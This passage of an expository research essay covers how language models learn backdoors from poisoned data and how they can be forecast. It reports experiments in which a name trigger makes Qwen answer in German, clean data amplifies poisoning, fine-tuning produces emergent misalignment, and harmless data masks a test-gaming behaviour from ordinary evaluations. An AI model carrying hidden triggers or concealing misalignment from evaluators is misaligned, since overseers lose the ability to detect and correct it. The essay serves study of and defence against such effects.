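A critical nucleus would require a fixed number of poisoned documents, but ordinary learning explains the fixed number more simply. The trigger never appears in clean text, so training on clean text hardly weakens the link between the trigger and the gibberish, and each poisoned document strengthens that link a little. The researchers tested only three counts in these models (100, 250 and 500 documents), too few to distinguish a sharp threshold from a steep but smooth rise.

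Another experiment supports the view that models learn gradually. Souly and colleagues continued training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, adding a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. When they packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates. Chen and colleagues likewise found that natural examples did more to develop an induction head when spread over more steps.

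When training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the batches. The poisoned examples therefore did not set off a process that ordinary training then completed. This doesn't contradict nucleation theory, since training on clean text does not reinforce the backdoor.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

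Clean data can increase the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write lists of numbers while instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but a model trained on enough of them can pick up the preference for German through subtle statistical patterns. Every request for these lists came from a user named Michael. The same model wrote the clean lists without the instruction, for users with other names or no name.

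The table shows how often the fine-tuned model then answered Michael's ordinary questions in German.

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Answers in German |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | at most 4.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 58.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0% |

The model never answered in German when it trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, even for as many steps as on the largest mixture, so longer training does not explain the difference. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. Adding general instructions instead of clean lists had no effect, and removing the names from all the lists eliminated the German answers.

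Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German to the task, which is the stronger signal, and ordinary questions don't involve that task. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In the simple model, the share of the trait that passes to the new model is

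L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With q = 1 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L then rises from 0.03 without clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples.

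Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is enough to predict the outcome. At a share of 30%, the formula gives 0.81 for 9,000 poisoned examples out of 30,000, but only 0.04 for 90 out of 300. The number of poisoned examples limits L, which cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen began answering in German at about 500 poisoned ones. The formula rises smoothly, so it explains why a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed without assuming a critical size. But it does not explain every result. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. Very large amounts of clean data weakened the effect again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

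These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, whose fine-tuning data always paired the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were refused. The data therefore already showed the contrast between requests with and without the trigger, so adding more clean data made little difference.

The effect does not depend on hidden patterns in lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues also trained Qwen on 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, all answered with obsolete names. Qwen then answered Michael's other questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, raised the rate to 71.9%.

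### Misalignment and its reversal

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

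*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Such a quick recovery suggests that the barrier around the misaligned state is very low or absent.

Part of the recovery may have nothing to do with alignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate realignment at first, then traced most of it to a difference in response length between the two datasets. After the researchers equalised the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. A test for hysteresis would require matched datasets and several doses in each direction.

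In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to test directly whether a model could fit the narrow data equally well and remain better aligned. They found no strong example. Their result does not support the idea of two competing states that fit the data equally well, although other changes to training might still reveal them.

Measuring misalignment is also a problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which using different judges or thresholds on the same answers substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. The rate also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Until researchers agree on a better order parameter, a sudden change in this rate is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model.

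Harmless data can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples in which the model is told to do whatever passes a test and games it. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced four fifths of the examples with harmless ones that used a normal instruction, the rate under the original instruction rose to 15.7%. Under the normal instruction it stayed at about 4.5%, so a test that used only ordinary prompts would have missed the change. A model that no longer seems misaligned after training on 200 harmless examples therefore needs testing on prompts that resemble those in its earlier training, too.

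### Filtering a subject out of the training data

Developers can remove text about hazardous subjects from the training data before training starts, rather than correct the model afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Fine-tuning a model to refuse only suppresses its knowledge, and further fine-tuning may bring that knowledge out again, whereas a model that was never trained on a subject has to learn it first.

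How thorough such a filter must be depends on whether the model's ability is determined by the number of relevant documents or by their share of the training data. If the original data contain a million documents on a subject and the filter removes 99% of them, the subject's share falls a hundredfold, but 10,000 documents remain, 40 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. However, every poisoned document repeated the same association, while technical knowledge consists of many separate facts, each of which may appear in only a few documents. The same filter could therefore prevent the model from learning most of that knowledge.

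Like dilution, filtering removes nearly all the driving force for learning the subject. Training the model on the removed documents restores that force, so filtering only delays someone who can do this. The length of the delay depends on how much text and computation the training takes. Filtering also cannot stop a capable model from using information that a user puts in the prompt.

The results of Clarke and colleagues show another limit of filters, which usually check each document separately. The 5,000 poisoned lists looked harmless and had no visible effect when the researchers trained on them alone. They worked only when combined with clean data, so a developer would have to test the whole mixture to discover the problem.

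## Forecasting when a capability will appear

A developer who wants to use a data seed to make a capability appear earlier, or a filter to prevent it, needs to know when it would have appeared otherwise. A forecast can cover the order in which capabilities appear, the time or loss at which one appears, or how much that time varies between runs that differ only in their initialisation seed. Success with one of these doesn't guarantee success with the others. A forecaster may know that a model will learn to add before it learns to multiply without knowing the step at which it will learn either. An accurate average time is also of little use for predicting a single run if runs differ widely.

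Researchers can use the training settings and text to predict when induction heads will form, and the restricted loss falls before a network groks. In both cases, researchers knew which circuit to look for. For most abilities of large language models, nobody knows the circuit, so forecasters have to rely on test scores and loss.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. They collected many tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which models scored near chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

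Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. Exact match gives credit only for a perfect answer, so the model's score is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 50 tokens |
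|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Accuracy per token rises smoothly by less than a quarter, while exact match on ten tokens, which requires all ten to be right, jumps from about 0.11 to 0.82. On 50 tokens, the model seems to have no ability until it gets about 90% of tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large test collection, occurred under two all-or-nothing metrics. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the curves became much smoother.

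Some abilities are easier to forecast when accuracy per token follows a smooth trend, because a forecaster can extend the trend and then calculate exact match from it. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one early mistake in a long answer often causes others. The jump in exact match still matters in practice, since a computer program with one wrong line may not run.

Both papers compare finished models of different sizes, so neither directly addresses transitions within a training run. The choice of metric also can't explain sudden changes in the loss itself, such as the drops that occur when induction heads form.

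*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) examined a task scored on a single token. The model reads a string of numbers, then part of the same string again, and must predict the next number. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero for most of training, then rose sharply to about 0.6.

Multiplying over many tokens can't cause that jump, but measuring probability instead of loss can still make a change look more sudden, because probability equals exp(−loss). If the loss on this token fell steadily from 7 to 0.5, the probability would stay below 5% for about 60% of that time and then climb to 61%. The same work provides better evidence of a sudden change, from an artificial task where each output depends on a few of the inputs. The loss on single output tokens stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly, so the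 choice of metric does not explain the suddenness.

### The order in which skills arrive

In April 2026, researchers proposed the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which is that language models acquire skills in a similar order even when their size and training data differ. The researchers tested models of up to 13 billion weights on simple tasks, such as changing the form of a word, and on combinations of these tasks. They recorded when each model's accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold.

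Skills appeared in a similar order across 45 pairs of models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders). If the ranks behave like normally distributed scores, about four out of five pairs of skills appear in the same order in both models. Combined tasks usually came after their components, which fits Dong's finding that the wait depends on how many parts are still missing.

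The researchers also predicted how accuracy on combined tasks would change during training, without first testing the models on those tasks. They compared the internal representation of each new task with those of tasks they had already tracked, since accuracy tended to develop similarly on tasks with similar representations. The predictions explained 68 to 84% of the variation in accuracy (R²), depending on the model.

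An experimenter who knows the order in which skills appear knows which component to reinforce first, but can't predict from the order alone when each skill will appear. Two models can learn 20 skills in the same order, with one taking a tenth of the time. The tasks were also simple ones that models of this size do learn, so the result may not extend to abilities that no model has yet shown.

Growth from a saddle gives some reason to expect skills to appear in a stable order, because the network learns stronger features first whatever its random starting weights. The exception is when two features are almost equally strong. The data mixture sets those strengths, so re-weighting the data could swap two skills that appear close together, but moving a late skill to the front would take a large change.

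### Differences between runs

If runs divide into successes and failures, their average score hides what happens in any single run. Suppose every run ends with a score of 5% or 95%, and a larger model raises the share of successful runs from 20% to 60%. The average rises smoothly from 23% to 59%, but the median jumps from 5% to 95%. A laboratory that trains one model of each size may see a sharp jump at either size, or none.

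In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small transformers of each size, changing only the initialisation seed. The tasks were artificial, such as adding numbers longer than those in the training data. Over a range of sizes, the scores formed two groups, and the share of runs in the better group changed gradually with size. The two groups also appeared when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the division does not come from an all-or-nothing metric. For such abilities, a forecast should give the probability of success at each size.

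Models trained on ordinary text show a similar spread in when they learn the number-copying task. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* tested Pythia models of several sizes, with ten initialisation seeds per size and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Models of the same size solved the task at widely different points in training, and some never did. Larger models succeeded more often and, on average, much earlier.

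These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Aoyama and colleagues, who found that neither model size nor the initialisation seed made much difference to when induction heads form, because the two measured different things. Their formula puts the first bend in the prefix-matching score at about step 390 for Pythia's settings, before the first of the 1,000-step checkpoints. A general copying circuit can therefore start forming at a predictable time, while the ability to continue a particular kind of string appears much later and less predictably.

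To find out what changed at the jump, the researchers copied attention patterns, one head at a time, from a checkpoint just after the jump into one just before it. Copying the patterns of only two heads recovered most of the improvement. In the artificial tasks, where they knew which tokens the model should attend to, they pushed its attention towards those tokens, and the plateau disappeared. The model had therefore spent the plateau finding the right attention pattern.

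Adding heads helped more than enlarging them, as if each head had a separate chance of finding the pattern. If the waiting times for H heads were independent and exponential with mean T, the time to the first success would have a mean and standard deviation of T/H, so using 16 heads instead of one would make both 16 times smaller. The number of heads would then play the same role as the volume V in the nucleation formula exp(−JVt).

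However, the researchers attribute most of the variation to the starting weights rather than to a chance event that could happen at any step. If they are right, the models resemble the water samples of Huang and colleagues, which looked identical but had different barriers. Training several models from the same starting weights with different data orders would show how much of the variation remains.

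### Capabilities at a given loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use perplexity, a function of loss, as a common scale for comparing their models' progress, and should base shared safety standards on it. He measures it on base models, which have only learned to predict text and have not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

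Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity, on text it has not seen. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 0.91 thus corresponds to a geometric mean probability of exp(−0.91), or about 40%.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the levels that Pachocki gives. The probabilities in the table follow from the formula.

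| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model or capability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics begin |
| about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | further transformative capabilities expected |

Small differences in loss add up over long texts. When the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76, each token becomes about 4% more probable on average, and a passage of 100 tokens becomes about 55 (e⁴) times more probable. A smooth fall in loss could therefore lead to a sudden run of correct long solutions, for the same reason that exact match jumps when accuracy per token rises. This is only a possible explanation, because the losses come from computer code and the breakthroughs from mathematics.

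The level of 0.76 was also observed after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 gives a level in advance, but "transformative capabilities" could describe many outcomes. A stricter test would name specific unsolved tasks and the loss at which a model should solve them.

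To predict when models will reach a given loss, a forecaster also has to know how fast the loss will fall. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

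This change would have made a forecast from late 2025 badly wrong. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's, almost three years after GPT-4. At the old rate, the loss would have taken almost seven more years to reach 0.76, but OpenAI had a model at that level within a year. Going from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 would take about five to six months at the new rate, compared with about three to four years at the old one. Even if a capability always appears at a known loss, a forecast of its date can be only as accurate as the forecast of the loss.

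### What loss leaves out

Loss measures only part of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki by publishing the company's loss curve. He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

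OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but differed in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain 16.6 points a year on its index of capabilities. If the two scales are comparable, the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress that does not show up in the loss. Pachocki's post also notes that reasoning step by step before answering, which helps models solve hard problems, does not lower their perplexity.

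Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much scores improve over time at a fixed loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The base model's loss and the release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores on Epoch's index. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress was independent of loss.

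If an ability requires a certain score on the index, the loss threshold for that ability therefore rises over time, and a base model with a higher loss will be enough next year. Correcting for this by 6.9 points a year could improve a forecast, but the figure comes from only 19 models, and Ivanov doubts that it applies unchanged to the leading laboratories' closed models.

Losses are also hard to compare between models, because models may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. If a new system divides the same text into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model has the same total but a loss of 1.0 per token. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, relays Kaplan's warning that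 only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, since each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

OpenAI used a fixed set of its own code for these measurements and acknowledges that the set is small. Newer models train more on code, so part of the recent fall might reflect that rather than general improvement. Ivanov's results make this less likely. He corrected for the models' different tokens and measured loss on web text, code and other material written after their training data ended. His conclusions hardly changed with the choice of text.

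Models with equal loss can differ in ability, even when they use the same tokens and similar training data. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on a range of tests once their losses were equal, and began to exceed chance at about the same loss. But Pythia models of one size that differed only in their initialisation seed reached similar losses and still differed greatly on particular tasks, such as copying numbers. Loss is an average over every token in the text, and a single skill may affect very few of them. Loss may therefore be a poor predictor of when a particular ability will appear, even if it predicts the average of many abilities well.

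Loss becomes even less informative when developers have a reason to influence it. Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on loss limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In Ivanov's extreme example of how such a limit could fail, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could otherwise be as capable as any other. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning. Raising a model's loss artificially or shifting to reinforcement learning would break the relation between loss and ability that the forecasts depend on.

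### Fine-tuning weaker models as a probe

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used small datasets to forecast when capabilities will appear. They asked how much better a model would have to be to succeed at a task on which all current models perform at chance when given a few examples in the prompt. Test scores can't answer this question because they are equally bad for every model.

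Fine-tuning reveals differences that the scores hide. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the task, models that had been at chance began to succeed, and with more fine-tuning data, even weaker ones did. The forecast takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune a series of models on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount, find the pretraining loss at which accuracy first rises above chance.
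3. Fit a curve to the way this point moves as the amount of data shrinks, and extend it to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that accuracy rises above chance at a loss of 2.4 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2.3 with 1,000 and 2.2 with 100. Extending the pattern to ten examples gives a loss of 2.1, so a forecaster would expect the ability to appear without fine-tuning in models that reach about that loss.

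The researchers tested the method on exam questions, school mathematics, common-sense questions and judgements of grammar. Larger open models could already do these tasks, so the researchers could forecast those models' results using only the smaller models, then check the forecasts. In the best cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would succeed. That is a small increase compared with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which outside estimates put at tens of times.

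The fine-tuning data serve as a data seed for measuring how far away a transition is. Xue and colleagues made a similar measurement when they found that smaller flakes of graphene oxide needed more supercooling to start a crystal. A smaller dataset likewise needs more favourable conditions. But a smooth relation between data and loss does not imply a critical size, and a better model would also need fewer examples through ordinary learning.

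The method has two weaknesses that matter for sudden transitions. It needs suitable training examples, which may not exist for an ability that nobody has seen. It also assumes that the curve continues smoothly to very small amounts of data. Clarke and colleagues found that 5,000 poisoned examples had no visible effect on a model until they were mixed with clean ones, so a weak response to fine-tuning can mean either that the ability is far away or that the examples are badly chosen.

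Later forecasts have mostly used other signals, such as base-model loss and, in the implicit curriculum study, internal representations. No laboratory appears to have used fine-tuning to forecast an ability that all its models lacked, published that forecast, then trained the next model and reported whether the forecast was right.

### Can a data seed make the timing predictable?

Manufacturers add seed crystals partly to make every batch crystallise at about the same time. Large enough seeds remove the random wait for the first nucleus, so batches crystallise sooner and their timing varies less. If data seeds had the same effect, an engineer could schedule a capability transition instead of forecasting it.

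No published experiment appears to have shown that a data seed makes the timing of a transition more consistent across runs. Most studies of data seeds report that a transition came earlier, based on a few runs or an average, and don't report whether the timing varied less. When Wang and Murfet added "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count parentheses, so the networks became more alike in the rule they learned but not in when they learned it. Pushing a model's attention towards the right tokens removed the plateau in artificial tasks, but this changed the network directly rather than its data, and the published curves average only three runs.

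The equation for growth from a saddle shows why an earlier transition is not necessarily more predictable. In the two-layer linear network, the delay before the transition is ln(s/a₀)/(2s), where s is the strength of the feature in the data and a₀ is its starting strength in the network. The table compares two runs with s = 1 and different starting strengths.

| Change | Delay from a₀ = 10⁻⁸ | Delay from a₀ = 10⁻⁶ | Difference |
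|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| Starting strength multiplied by 10 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Feature twice as strong throughout | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 10⁻⁵ added to starting strength | 5.8 | 5.7 | 0.05 |

Extra examples that briefly strengthen the feature early in training multiply its strength by the same factor in every run. Each transition then comes earlier by the same amount, so the spread in transition times doesn't change. To narrow the spread greatly, a data seed has to add the same amount of strength to the feature in every run, and that amount has to be much larger than the random differences between runs. Sparse inputs in a parity task might do this, because they show the network directly which bits matter.

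Such a head start would narrow the spread even without a barrier, so narrowing alone would not be evidence of nucleation, but the way it depends on the size of the head start could be. At a saddle, the spread shrinks gradually as the head start grows. In the example above, adding 10⁻⁷ halves the difference between the runs, and adding 10⁻⁶ cuts it to about 0.3. With a barrier, a data seed below the critical size would leave the spread almost unchanged, and one well above it would remove nearly all the random waiting.

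The experiment takes little compute with small networks. Researchers could train one group on a parity task with random inputs only, and other groups with a short first phase of sparse inputs, varying the length of that phase between groups. The number of runs matters most. If onset times are roughly normally distributed, researchers would detect a halving of the standard deviation only about half the time with ten runs per group, but about 95% of the time with 30.
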